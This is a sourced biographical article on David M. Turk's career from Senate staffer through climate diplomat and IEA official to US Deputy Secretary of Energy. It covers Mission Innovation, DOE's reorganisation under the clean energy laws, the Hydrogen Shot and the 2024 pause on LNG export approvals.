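# David M. Turk: from Senate staff and climate diplomacy to US Deputy Secretary of Energy

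## Who is David Turk, and how did he come to energy policy?

David M. Turk is an American lawyer and public official who served as Deputy Secretary of Energy, the second-ranking post in the US Department of Energy (DOE), from March 2021 to January 2025. He had previously worked for Congress, the State Department, the White House and the International Energy Agency (IEA), a Paris-based body that gives its member governments energy data and policy advice. As deputy secretary, he helped carry out the Biden administration's clean energy laws and argued for a large federal role in artificial intelligence at the department.

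His employers wrote most of the biographies that cover his earlier career, and they seldom gave dates. Congressional documents fill some of the gaps. Taken together, they suggest this order:

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| About 2001 to early 2007 | Legislative assistant and counsel to Senator Kent Conrad, then counsel to Senator Joe Biden on the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| From early 2007, end date unclear | Staff director of the House Oversight subcommittee on national security |
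| 2010, exact dates unclear | State Department, work on Senate approval of the New START treaty |
| 2011 to 2012 | Special Assistant to the President and senior director for legislative affairs, National Security Council |
| Between about 2012 and 2014 | Deputy Special Envoy for Climate Change, State Department |
| 2014 to 2016 | Deputy Assistant Secretary for International Climate and Technology, DOE |
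| September 2016 to early 2021 | IEA: division head, later deputy executive director |
| March 2021 to January 2025 | Deputy Secretary of Energy |
| Appointed October 2025 | Director of the Hewlett Foundation's environment programme |

### The department and its second-in-command

Energy supply is only part of what DOE does. The department maintains the country's nuclear weapons, provides fuel for the navy's reactors, works to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other states and to terrorists, and cleans up the sites that made bomb material during the Cold War. It also funds much of the country's basic research in the physical sciences, a good deal of it at 17 national laboratories. In *Statement of David M. Turk*, his written testimony to the Senate committee that considered his nomination, Turk (2021) conceded that this combination of work "can at first look like a Frankenstein's monster".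 He put the workforce at 110,000, including the many contractor employees at the laboratories and weapons sites. He saw a common thread in the way the country turns to DOE for solutions to its hardest problems.

Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, called the administration of federal energy policy the Department of Energy's "reason for being" at the hearing on 4 March 2021. He treated the department's work on weapons, clean-up and laboratories as further responsibilities, according to the committee's printed record of the hearing, *Turk Nomination* (2022).

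The president nominates the deputy secretary and the Senate confirms the choice. Manchin described the deputy as the department's chief operating officer, who manages its missions and a budget of more than $35 billion and must be ready to take over all the secretary's functions when the secretary is away. The Department of Energy's *David M. Turk*, a biography written after he left office, puts the organisation's later size at $50 billion a year. Much of the job is unglamorous. Turk said a deputy "needs to make the trains run on time", and one of Manchin's first requests was that he attend to more than 30 unfilled posts at a laboratory in Morgantown, West Virginia, which were waiting for the secretary's signature.

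### Rock Falls, Brookhaven and law school

Turk organised his 2021 testimony around five "formative experiences", and it remains the fullest account he has given of how he came to the job. He was addressing senators whose votes he needed, several of them from states that depend on coal, oil or gas. Each of the five stories clearly supported his case for becoming deputy secretary, which helps explain why he chose them but is no reason to doubt them.

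The first was his childhood in Rock Falls, Illinois, a small town whose largest employer was a steel mill known locally as "The Mill". It laid off more workers as he grew up, through no fault of theirs, and by his account the town had to fend for itself. He mentioned Rock Falls again later in the statement, when he argued that DOE should help communities in transition, meaning places that stand to lose jobs as the energy industry changes. He told the senators that such places did not want "hand-outs or empty promises".

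His second story was about DOE. In high school he won a place representing Illinois in a summer programme at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a DOE laboratory on Long Island, New York. He recalled deciding then that the department was special, and he linked that impression to his return as a full-time employee in 2014, at least two decades later. He had spent most of the intervening years on other things.

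Turk graduated from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and earned a law degree from the University of Virginia in 1999. Potomac Officers Club's *David Turk Takes on Role as Department of Energy Deputy Secretary*, an article on a site for government contractors, lists his undergraduate subjects as political science and government, and natural resources and environmental sciences. None of the official biographies covers the period between law school and his first job in Washington.

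### Two senators

That first job was with Kent Conrad, a Democrat who represented North Dakota in the Senate from 1987 to 2013. Turk worked for him for more than three years, as legislative assistant and as counsel. A legislative assistant covers a set of subjects for a senator, reading bills, drafting amendments and preparing the senator to vote or speak, while a counsel does similar work on legal questions. The White House's *President Biden Announces Additional Members of His Energy and Jobs Team* (2021) describes his Senate work as "primarily on national security issues". In his testimony, Turk instead gave the examples of a bus service to the town of Medora, flood protection around Devils Lake, and enough doctors for rural North Dakota. He counted this job as the third of his five experiences and said it taught him that public service could make a real difference to people's lives.

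Conrad returned to the Senate in 2021 to introduce Turk, his former aide, and told the committee that "if you wanted a job to get done, you gave it to Dave Turk". The praise is weak evidence because sponsors at confirmation hearings do not criticize nominees. Conrad also gave Turk's length of service and job titles, which are more useful.

Turk next became counsel to Joe Biden on the Senate Judiciary Committee, whose responsibilities include federal judgeships, criminal law and immigration. Committee counsels draft legislation and prepare senators to question witnesses, but no official biography describes what Turk worked on there. Biden later nominated him as deputy secretary.

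The usual dates for Turk's Senate years, 2001 to 2007, are plausible, though no official biography confirms the start date. Manchin spoke in 2021 of Turk's 20 years in important jobs, which suggests a start around 2001. The dates cannot include his next post, in the House of Representatives, although *David Turk*, a profile by the Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS), gives them in a sentence that also mentions that post. The House committee set up the subcommittee he directed at the start of the Congress that opened in January 2007. He had left the Senate by 5 March of that year, when the record of the subcommittee's first hearing lists him as staff director.

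### Investigating the national security agencies

In his new post, Turk was staff director of the Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs, part of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. He worked for the subcommittee's chairman, John Tierney, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Oversight committees investigate how the executive branch spends money and carries out the law. The staff director runs the staff's work of finding witnesses, requesting documents and preparing members to ask questions in public.

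The subcommittee held its first hearing inside Walter Reed, the army's main hospital in Washington, after *The Washington Post* reported that wounded soldiers were living there among mould and vermin. According to the printed record, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Is This Any Way to Treat Our Troops* (2008), two injured soldiers and the wife of a third testified, followed by the generals responsible. Tierney cited an internal army memorandum from September 2006, which warned that a decision to privatise services was driving skilled staff away and putting patient care at risk. He asked whether planners who expected a short war in Iraq had failed to provide for the injured. Three more hearings on military health care followed over the next year. At Tierney's suggestion, the army looked into appointing ombudsmen, officials who take up soldiers' complaints, and by November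 2008 it had about 60 at 32 locations.

The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Activities of the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (2009) counts 33 hearings by the subcommittee in 2007 and 2008. More of them concerned Pakistan than any other country, with six on its schools, its elections and US reimbursements to its army. The majority staff wrote a report calling the reimbursements ineffective and unaccountable. A series of three hearings examined what war or negotiation with Iran would involve. In another inquiry, government auditors went undercover to investigate online sales of sensitive military equipment, and executives from eBay and Craigslist testified.

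Some of this work was related to DOE's responsibilities. In three hearings in 2008, the subcommittee weighed the threat from ballistic missiles against the cost of defending against them. Missile defence was then the Pentagon's largest research programme, costing more than $10 billion a year. The subcommittee also invited French, Russian and other specialists to discuss how to strengthen the international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Only one hearing, in March 2008, was mainly about energy, covering cooperation with Latin America and its bearing on US security.

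It is hard to establish how much of this was Turk's doing. The committee's report names the members who led inquiries and trips abroad, but refers to everyone else only as staff. Chris Van Hollen, then a House member and later a senator, remembered Turk from official travel and hearings as well organised and responsive to both parties. It is also uncertain whether Turk stayed for all 33 hearings. Just Security's *Andy Wright*, a biography of another staff director of the subcommittee, says Wright held the post from 2007 to 2011, which overlaps with Turk's time. The record of March 2007 lists an Andy Wright as clerk. If he is the same man, the biography's dates may cover all his work for the subcommittee, including his time as clerk, and Turk could have left at any point before he joined the State Department.

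### The New START vote

Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in April 2010. The treaty limited the long-range nuclear weapons that each country could deploy, and it let each side inspect the other's forces. Under the US Constitution a president can make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree. The rule is deliberately hard to satisfy. A treaty binds the country under international law, often for many years, and the framers did not want one party or region to be able to commit the rest. (The Senate, strictly speaking, does not ratify anything. It votes on a resolution that allows the president to do so.)

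New START needed 67 votes if every senator voted. Democrats and their independent allies held 58 of the 100 seats in December 2010, so they needed nine Republicans. Many Republicans had doubts about the treaty's effect on missile defence, and some wanted firm promises of money for the DOE laboratories and plants that maintain the nuclear arsenal.

In a contest like this, the executive branch relies on liaison staff, who deal with Congress. They find out what each undecided senator wants to know, get answers from the relevant departments, arrange briefings, including secret ones, and report back on which objections might still lose the treaty votes. The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with thirteen Republicans in favour. With 97 senators voting, it needed 65 votes.

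Turk worked on the administration's side of this effort, and the White House's 2021 announcement credits him with "helping to coordinate" it from the State Department. The Department of Energy's *David M. Turk Sworn In as Deputy Secretary of Energy* (2021) repeats that wording, so the two count as one source. "Helping" is a modest claim for an official biography, and neither document describes what he did or which senators he dealt with.

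Turk probably worked on New START and served as Deputy Special Envoy for Climate Change in two separate jobs at the State Department. Both texts mention the treaty and the climate post in the same sentence, and later accounts have treated them as a single job. But the treaty vote came at the end of 2010, and the climate post seems to have come after Turk's time at the White House in 2011 and 2012, according to dates that Potomac Officers Club took from his LinkedIn profile. Manchin's remarks also suggest that Turk worked at the State Department twice. At the hearing, Manchin listed Turk's jobs backwards from the DOE job and mentioned the State Department before the White House. A week later, in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Business Meeting to Report the Nomination of David Turk* (2021), he listed them forwards from the House and again put the State Department first.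 Both orders make sense if Turk worked there both before and after the White House, though Manchin may not have meant either list as a strict chronology. He also mentioned a State Department post as deputy assistant secretary, which the official biographies leave out and which could be the job in which Turk worked on the treaty.

### Between Congress and the White House

Turk joined the staff of the National Security Council as Special Assistant to the President and senior director for legislative affairs. (The Department of Energy's *David Turk*, a biography from the Obama years, uses "Congressional Affairs", which means the same.) The council is the White House body through which the president's advisers and the heads of the security departments prepare decisions on foreign policy and defence. Turk's work there resembled what he had done on New START, but covered every subject the council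 dealt with.

Turk coordinated how the State Department, the Pentagon and the other security agencies dealt with Congress. Each has its own staff for this, and without coordination they can make different promises to the same committee. He also advised the council, before it settled on a policy, on how Congress was likely to receive it. There is no public record of which bills or disputes took up his time in 2011 and 2012. In his testimony to a Senate committee, he listed this job as his fourth formative experience and said it taught him that the country is stronger when Congress and the executive branch work together, a message that suited his audience. Jason Bordoff, who worked with him on Obama's council staff, described the practical value of this background to *The Washington Post*, in a remark that ICAS reprints: "He knows the Hill, DOE, and the White House".

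The fifth experience was his time at the IEA, where he learned to be a deputy. He told the senators that a good deputy puts ego aside, supports the leader and follows through. He did not mention the House investigations, New START or his climate post at the State Department. A steel town was probably a better opening than any of these, because coal and oil states were so well represented on the committee.

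Until about 2012, Turk's career was in national security and work with Congress. He had studied environmental science and directed the staff of a subcommittee that held one hearing on Latin American energy, but none of his jobs had energy or climate in its title. He changed fields when he was appointed Deputy Special Envoy for Climate Change. The official biographies give no reason for the change. The new job required much the same skills, because he had to bring agencies and governments with different interests to an agreement they could keep.

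## What did he do as a climate and energy diplomat?

Turk joined the State Department's climate office in about 2012 and became a deputy special envoy under Todd Stern, the Special Envoy for Climate Change. Stern led the American side of the talks on a new global climate agreement, which governments had agreed to conclude by 2015. His office wanted each country to set its own target for cutting emissions and then report on its progress. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had instead bound rich countries to negotiated targets and set none for China or India. The Paris conference adopted the American approach in December 2015.

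The office also dealt with other governments outside the UN talks. In 2012 the United States helped found a coalition to cut methane, soot and other pollutants that warm the climate quickly but don't stay in the air long. In 2013 it formed a working group with China on practical matters such as cutting emissions from heavy lorries and managing electricity grids.

Turk seems to have spent most of his time on international partnerships. The Department of Energy says he worked on "bilateral and multilateral partnerships to combat climate change", and IVECF, an energy conference in Vienna, says he helped coordinate them. Neither biography names a country or an agreement.

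Turk had probably moved to DOE before the best-known partnership of the period, the November 2014 climate deal between the United States and China. The United States promised to cut its emissions by up to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025, and China promised that its own would peak before 2030 (Joel Kirkland, *How Moniz pushed energy innovation onto Paris’ main stage*, 2015). Joe Manchin told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that Turk spent two years at DOE before he joined the IEA in September 2016, which would put his move to DOE a month or two before the deal. He could have worked on the preparations, but his biographies don't mention a role in the deal.

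### The promise to double research

At DOE, Turk became Deputy Assistant Secretary for International Climate and Technology and helped coordinate the department's clean energy work with other countries. Because DOE funds so much research, its climate diplomacy focused on technology. The main result of his time there was Mission Innovation, which 20 governments launched on 30 November 2015, the first day of the Paris conference. Each promised to seek to double its public spending on clean energy research and development within five years.

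According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), the founders accounted for more than 80 percent of the world's public spending of this kind. They were the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil, Chile, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Australia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. On the same day, Bill Gates and 27 other investors launched a separate fund-raising effort, the Breakthrough Energy Coalition. They promised long-term investment in young companies that had a working technology but could not yet attract ordinary investors.

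Turk explained the reasoning in a public webinar in June 2016, the Clean Energy Solutions Center's *Accelerating Clean Energy Innovation in the United States* (2016). He said that the national targets submitted in Paris did not add up to what scientists thought necessary, and that more people would buy clean technologies if research made them cheaper. He had told Kirkland in December 2015 that lower costs were also the way to get political leaders to set tougher targets later.

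Richard Kauffman, who ran energy policy for New York State, thought this argument was incomplete. He told Kirkland that solar power had become cheap through "the tremendous benefits of scale", after other countries decided to install it in large numbers, and that new technology had mattered much less. Mission Innovation did little to support large-scale installation. DOE left out programmes that help put existing technology into use when it worked out which of its programmes counted towards the pledge.

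Each government decided for itself what counted as clean energy research and what baseline level of spending it would double. The members published these baselines at their first ministerial meeting, in San Francisco in June 2016. The baselines totaled about $15 billion a year, so the goal was $30 billion a year by 2021. The European Union joined at the same meeting. Indonesia promised a ninefold increase, according to Mission Innovation (2016), which suggests that its baseline was small.

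The American baseline was $6.4 billion, about 40 percent of the total. Joseph Hezir, DOE's chief financial officer, told the same Clean Energy Solutions Center webinar that DOE's share was $4.8 billion, roughly half of its energy and science budget. He had excluded particle physics and similar basic science, as well as programmes for deploying technology. Doubling in five years requires growth of about 15 percent a year. The administration asked Congress to increase DOE's part by 21 percent in the first year, but Congress sets the budget, and the next president, Donald Trump, proposed deep cuts to the same research.

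### How far governments kept it

*Mission Innovation, Phase 2* (2023), a report by the Washington think tank ITIF, found that Britain was the only member to meet the target of doubling its spending by 2020. Six members had cut theirs. ITIF had called for the doubling goal before it was adopted. Its headline figure is an average increase of 16 percent, which counts Chile as much as the United States. The members' total spending in the report's table rose by 27 percent after inflation, from $21.1 billion to $26.8 billion, and American spending rose by 36 percent. These figures exclude China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which did not report the data.

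Mission Innovation gives a happier account. By its count, members were spending $5.8 billion a year more after five years, and six countries had doubled their spending. The think tank's figures for those six, in millions of 2022 dollars, are hard to square with this:

| Country | 2015 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 583 | 907 | +56% |
| Chile | 13 | 6 | −52% |
| Japan | 2,874 | 3,311 | +15% |
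| Netherlands | 265 | 409 | +54% |
| Norway | 300 | 297 | −1% |
| United Kingdom | 652 | 1,390 | +113% |

Much of the difference probably arose because governments could choose their own baselines. A government could double its spending on the programmes it had labelled as its contribution while its total spending on clean energy research barely changed. ITIF used the data that governments report to the IEA, and complained that Mission Innovation gave no sources for its own numbers.

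An extra $5.8 billion is 39 percent of the original $15 billion. The Climate Policy Lab's *The Important Outcomes of Mission Innovation* gives a similar figure, "almost 40%", and still judges the initiative a success. The real increase was therefore between a quarter and two fifths, depending on whose definitions are used.

Some of that money might have come without Mission Innovation. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and the University of California, Berkeley, found that, in eight large economies, competition from China had been pushing up clean energy budgets since well before 2015. But they also found significant increases for at least three years after the launch, and documents in which governments gave Mission Innovation as the reason. This is better evidence of an effect than the totals are, and the pledge appears to have raised its signatories' spending even though most of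 them broke it.

### Did Turk spearhead it?

Turk's biographies have given him more credit for Mission Innovation over time. In 2020 the IEA wrote that he "helped spearhead the creation and launch" of the initiative. A biography from his years as deputy secretary at the Department of Energy also describes him as helping to spearhead the launch. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Dave Turk*, which Columbia University published after he left government, describes him as "spearheading" it rather than helping to.

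Participants gave the main credit for Mission Innovation to people other than Turk. Kirkland interviewed the energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, and his senior staff within weeks of the launch. Kirkland traced the idea of a large increase in research spending to two 2010 reports, one by a presidential council that included Moniz and the other by a group of business leaders that included Bill Gates. In August 2015 Gates wrote to Moniz proposing to pair private investment with government pledges to double research budgets. Moniz and his staff began calling other governments. Over 36 hours at the end of September, Obama, Gates, Moniz and the French president, François Hollande, pressed the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to join, because they did not want the plan to look like a project of rich countries. Modi suggested the initiative's name.

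Someone close to Gates told Kirkland that it would not have happened without Moniz. At the launch, Obama called Modi and Gates "two of the driving forces" (Obama, 2015, *Remarks Announcing the Mission Innovation Initiative in Le Bourget, France*). Turk appears in Kirkland's article only as an official explaining the policy.

Articles like this one tend to focus on ministers and billionaires, but someone also had to turn a telephone campaign into a text that 20 governments would sign, and Turk's office was the obvious place for that work. He also wrote the White House's *Announcing Mission Innovation* (2015) with Paul Bodnar of the National Security Council, and presented the whole initiative at the webinar seven months later. "Helped spearhead" is a fair description of his part as a senior official, since most of the credit for leading the initiative belongs to Moniz and Gates.

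### A new home for the Clean Energy Ministerial

The IEA also credits Turk with having "led the process to revamp and upgrade the Clean Energy Ministerial", a forum of energy ministers that had met every year since 2010. The ministerial aimed to get governments to use what already existed, such as efficient lighting, electric cars and better-run power grids, whereas Mission Innovation focused on invention. The ministerial had always been informal and largely American, with its small permanent staff at DOE.

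The ministers agreed on a second phase, "CEM 2.0", at Mérida in Mexico in May 2015 and created a steering committee, according to the Clean Energy Ministerial. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–2 June 2016* (2016) records a general consensus in San Francisco a year later on a written, legally non-binding framework and on moving the secretariat to the IEA. Several other countries offered money or staff, so the United States would no longer be supporting the forum alone.

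Most of the framework concerns how to keep a voluntary group active. The draft, attached to the Council of the European Union's *Commission Decision on the endorsement on behalf of the European Union* (2016), provides for a steering committee of six to eight members serving two-year terms. Any three members can start a joint project without the others' agreement if they have a work plan and the means to carry it out. Independent experts review the projects. A country may lose its membership if its minister or deputy stays away for two years running and it takes no part in any project.

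These arrangements lasted. Members reaffirmed the framework in 2021, and the forum later grew to 29 members, according to the IEA's *Clean Energy Ministerial*. (The same page dates the secretariat's time at the agency from 2018, although the IEA had announced in 2016 that it would open that year.)

The claim that Turk led the process is harder to check. Moniz chaired the San Francisco meeting and presented the framework, while Denmark spoke for the group of countries that had drafted it. DOE was running the secretariat, so an official in Turk's position could well have managed the negotiations. But the claim comes from the organisation that hired him three months after ministers chose it to take over the secretariat.

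### Four and a half years at the IEA

Industrial countries founded the IEA in 1974 to coordinate their response to oil supply disruptions. Fatih Birol, who became executive director in 2015, wanted it to cover all forms of energy and to work more closely with countries such as China and India. Turk joined in September 2016 as head of the Energy Environment Division and later ran the Strategic Initiatives Office, according to the IEA's *Dave Turk*. In September 2018 he was also acting head of the directorate for sustainability, technology and outlooks, according to ICAS, which lists him under that title for a speech he gave that month in Taiyuan, China. A permanent director arrived on 1 October.

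Turk became acting deputy executive director of the IEA at the beginning of 2020, when Paul Simons left, and was still using that title when he testified to the Senate in June. He took up the permanent post in October 2020, according to the IEA's *Leadership*, a page of staff biographies. Manchin included the acting period when he told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources in March 2021 that Turk had been deputy for the past 14 months. Turk held the permanent post for about five months before he returned to DOE, and Mary Warlick, a former American ambassador, succeeded him.

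His biographies highlight three IEA analyses but again differ on his role, saying that he was "instrumental" in them, "directed" them or "helped lead" them. "Helped lead" is probably the safest description, because large teams produce IEA reports.

*Tracking Clean Energy Progress* regularly assessed whether technologies were spreading fast enough to meet the world's climate goals. The IEA rated each one green if it was on track, amber if it needed more effort and red if it was well behind. In 2018 only 4 of 38 were green, including solar panels and electric cars. The colours made the results easy to grasp, but the IEA judged each technology against one of its own scenarios, and a different scenario could have changed the ratings.

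The IEA prepared *The Future of Hydrogen* (2019) for Japan's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Hydrogen releases no carbon dioxide when burned, but nearly all of it was made from natural gas and coal, which released about 830 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Making hydrogen with renewable electricity cost about $3 to $7.50 a kilogram, compared with roughly $1 to $3 from natural gas. The IEA thought the cost of renewable hydrogen could fall 30 percent by 2030.

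The 2019 report recommended starting in industrial ports, such as those around the North Sea and on the American Gulf Coast. Refineries and chemical plants there already used hydrogen in bulk, so a cleaner supply would have customers from the first day, and nearby ships and lorries could use it later. The report also warned that hydrogen had seen false starts before. The case for starting with existing users still looks sound, but progress has been slow. By the IEA's count in 2025, low-emission hydrogen made up less than 1 percent of world production, and the output that developers were planning for 2030 had shrunk by about a quarter in a year. Inflation and higher interest rates had made the equipment more expensive.

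*Digitalization and Energy* (2017) was mostly about savings. The IEA estimated that better use of data could save the world's power companies about $80 billion a year, and that appliances and car chargers that run when electricity is cheap would avoid $270 billion of investment in the grid. It also estimated that self-driving cars might halve the energy used in road transport or more than double it, depending on how much people increased their travel.

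Data centres used about 194 terawatt-hours in 2014, around 1 percent of the world's electricity. The IEA expected their workload to triple by 2020 but their electricity use to rise by only 3 percent, because the machines were becoming much more efficient. Later estimates suggest the forecast was about right up to 2020. The IEA did not try to predict the longer run, and consumption then rose quickly, partly because of AI. In 2025 the agency estimated that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, and it expected that figure to more than double by 2030.

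## What did he do as Deputy Secretary of Energy, and what came after?

Turk's confirmation was easier than most in a divided Senate. A Senate committee approved him by 20 votes to 0 on 11 March 2021, a week after his hearing, according to The Hill's *Senate panel unanimously advances Biden pick for deputy Energy chief*. The full Senate confirmed him on 24 March by 98 votes to 2. Only Republicans Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky voted no, as reported in ExchangeMonitor's *Senate Confirms Turk to be DOE DepSec, 98-2* (2021). Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm swore him in the next day.

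The committee's senior Republican, John Barrasso of Wyoming, supported Turk but accused the Biden administration of having "declared war on energy". Barrasso liked Turk's commitment to carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and factories so it can be stored or used. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, called his dealings with Turk "refreshing [and] pragmatic".

Turk had told the senators that "energy is good" and that emissions were the problem. Barrasso read him a list of facts about American oil, gas and coal, including high production, well-paid jobs and exports to allies, and asked whether each was good or bad. Turk answered "good thing" to almost all. He avoided the harder questions. When Mike Lee of Utah asked about the pause on new oil and gas leases on federal land, Turk said that was a matter for the Interior Department. James Lankford of Oklahoma had to ask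 several times how long Americans would keep using petrol engines before Turk said they would do so through this decade and the next.

Turk wanted a full American supply chain for critical minerals, from mining to recycling. An electric car needs about five times the critical minerals of a conventional one, he said, and the United States relied too heavily on China and the Congo for them. He also promised to rebuild DOE's policy office so that it could plan power lines across state boundaries. By his account, the office had shrunk from 80 people or more under Obama to four or five. He knew about the staffing problems because he had been deputy head of the team that reviewed the department for Biden before the inauguration.

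His written answers in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Questions for the Record Submitted to Mr. David M. Turk* (2021) followed the same pattern. Asked when the government should let utilities burn coal, he wrote about carbon capture instead. He was clearer on nuclear power, saying he wanted to keep existing reactors running and help companies build new designs.

### A research department learns to build

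Congress soon gave DOE far more money than it usually handled. The infrastructure law of November 2021 provided about $62 billion, and the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 added about $35 billion. The second law also raised the lending capacity of the department's Loan Programs Office roughly tenfold, to about $400 billion. Much of the new money was for building hydrogen plants, carbon capture projects, battery factories and power lines.

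DOE had mainly funded research, where a manager can spread money over many small grants and accept that most will lead nowhere. Paying half the cost of a billion-dollar plant requires judging whether the company can raise the other half, get permits and find customers. In February 2022 Granholm therefore divided the department's energy work between two under secretaries. The Under Secretary for Science and Innovation took charge of basic and applied research and most of the national laboratories, and the Under Secretary for Infrastructure took demonstration projects, lending and the electricity grid. A third under secretary continued to run the nuclear weapons programme.

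Four new offices reported to the infrastructure side:

| Office | Main work |
|---|---|
| Clean Energy Demonstrations | First large plants using new technologies, with more than $20 billion |
| Grid Deployment | Power lines and keeping existing plants open |
| Manufacturing and Energy Supply Chains | Factories for batteries and other equipment |
| State and Community Energy Programs | Grants to states and cities, including home insulation |

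The Department of Energy says that Turk "orchestrated" the reorganisation with Granholm and had "a leading role" in carrying out the spending laws. Columbia University and the Conservation Fund repeat this wording in their biographies of him, so they don't independently confirm it. The claim is still plausible, because reorganising a department is normally the chief operating officer's work and Turk had arrived with a list of understaffed offices.

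The department's inspector general warned from the start that so much money, passing through new offices with new staff, carried a high risk of fraud and waste. In December 2024 she reported her most serious finding, that the Loan Programs Office had not properly checked its contractors for conflicts of interest, and advised it to stop making loans until it had. The office disagreed and kept lending until the end of Biden's term, closing a $15 billion loan guarantee for the Californian utility PG&E in the final week. During Turk's confirmation, Barrasso had asked him how he would protect taxpayers if a borrower went bankrupt, and Turk had promised only to review the programmes.

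### Hydrogen for a dollar

Turk mentioned "Earthshots" at his confirmation hearing, three months before DOE launched the first one, so he was involved with the idea early. He wanted the national laboratories, the applied research offices and ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk research, to work on the same problem at the same time. Each Earthshot gave them a shared target, usually a price.

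The first was the Hydrogen Shot of June 2021. Clean hydrogen then cost about $5 a kilogram to make with renewable electricity, and DOE wanted to cut that by 80 percent, to $1, within a decade. The target is very demanding because splitting water to make a kilogram of hydrogen takes 50 to 55 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs at least $1 even at 2 cents a kilowatt-hour. American factories were paying about 7 cents. A producer would need extremely cheap power and equipment that was much cheaper and more efficient. Hydrogen made from natural gas with carbon capture also counted, and its cost was already much closer to $1.

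Congress helped by funding regional "hubs" in the infrastructure law to bring producers and users together, an approach Turk had supported at the IEA. In 2023 DOE chose seven hubs to share up to $7 billion. The Inflation Reduction Act also offered producers a tax credit of up to $3 a kilogram. A tax credit lowers the price customers pay, but the Hydrogen Shot aimed to lower the cost of production. In 2024, three years into the programme, DOE put that cost at about $5 to $7 a kilogram for hydrogen made with one common type of electrolyser, the machine that splits water, and there had been no visible progress towards $1.

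Turk presented the Earthshots to other governments in November 2021 at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. In *Deputy Secretary David Turk Remarks at COP26 UNFCCC Plenary* (2021), he compared them to the Apollo programme and described two more. One aimed to cut by 90 percent the cost of storing electricity for more than ten hours, and the other to remove carbon dioxide from the air for less than $100 a ton. He argued that cheaper technology would spread to countries such as India without anyone having to force it on them.

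The comparison with Apollo is limited because NASA was its own customer and could pay whatever a moon landing cost, whereas clean hydrogen has to compete with a cheaper product. Turk also told the conference that Congress had passed or would soon pass nearly $800 billion for climate and clean energy. Manchin blocked the larger part of that the following month, and the law that eventually replaced it was much smaller.

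In September 2022 the United States hosted ministers in Pittsburgh from Mission Innovation and the Clean Energy Ministerial, the two forums Turk had worked on under Obama. He chaired a discussion there on winning public support for nuclear power. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Statement from Deputy Secretary Turk on Advancing Nuclear Deployment for Global Energy*, his summary issued with Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, called for easier financing and early work with the communities that would live near reactors. At COP28 in Dubai in December 2023, the United States and more than 20 other countries set a goal of tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. The Center on Global Energy Policy credits Turk with leading American delegations to climate conferences, but does not list them or describe any part he played in Dubai.

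### How DOE decides on gas exports

The largest public dispute of his time in office was over liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is natural gas cooled into a liquid so that ships can carry it. A company that wants to export LNG from the United States generally needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to build the terminal and from DOE to send the gas abroad.

DOE's decision depends first on where the gas is going. Congress has declared that exports to countries with a suitable free trade agreement, such as South Korea, are in the public interest, and DOE has to approve them. For all other countries, including Japan, China and the members of the European Union, DOE makes a public interest determination:

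1. It publishes the application and invites comments.
2. It weighs the likely effects on American gas prices and the economy, on national security and allies, and on the environment. For this it relies on general studies that it updates every few years.
3. It approves the application unless it finds that the exports "will not be consistent with the public interest". The law therefore favours the exporter.
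4. It sets a volume and a period, usually to 2050. The company has seven years to start exporting.

Most of the customers are in the second group of countries, so banks seldom lend for a terminal without this approval. Charlie Riedl of the Center for LNG, an industry group, put the cost of a terminal at $15 billion to $20 billion.

Turk had spoken well of LNG exports before he joined the Biden administration. In June 2020 he appeared before the Senate committee on behalf of the IEA and submitted his *Written Testimony* (2020) on the effects of the pandemic. At his 2021 confirmation hearing, Barrasso quoted him as saying at that earlier appearance that American LNG played "a unique role" in global supply security. Turk did not retract the remark, and said it was much better for Japan to buy its energy from the United States than from Russia. He added that gas could help the climate where it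 replaced coal or diesel. But he insisted that DOE had to judge each application on its own facts, and he would not tell Lee what kind he might refuse.

### The pause

On 26 January 2024 DOE paused decisions on applications to export liquefied natural gas (LNG) to countries without a US free trade agreement while it updated its studies, with an exception for national security emergencies. Two weeks later Turk defended the pause before the Senate committee. Axios' *What we learned on LNG* (2024) described it as quickly becoming the most important energy issue of that year's election.

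His case rested on how fast exports had grown since DOE's last economic study in 2018. The figures come from *Testimony of David Turk, Deputy Secretary, U.S. Department of Energy* (2024), his written statement, except the last, which he gave at the hearing:

| | Billion cubic feet a day |
|---|---|
| Export capacity in 2018 | under 4 |
| Export capacity in early 2024 | 14 |
| Expected by 2030, including plants under construction | 26 |
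| All exports already authorised | 48 |
| Further applications affected by the pause | 11.2 |

DOE had already authorised exports equal to nearly half of the country's natural gas production of 104.4 billion cubic feet a day. Turk said it would be irresponsible to approve more without knowing the consequences.

Senators from both parties attacked Turk over the pause on LNG export approvals. *The Administration's Pause on Liquefied Natural Gas (LNG) Export Approvals* (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, 2025) gives the fullest account. Barrasso called the pause an election-year gift to environmental activists. Manchin, a Democrat, largely agreed. He said the White House had mentioned climate and the environment more than 35 times in its announcements but had never mentioned the war in Ukraine. He argued that DOE had no new evidence and should have finished its study before pausing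 approvals.

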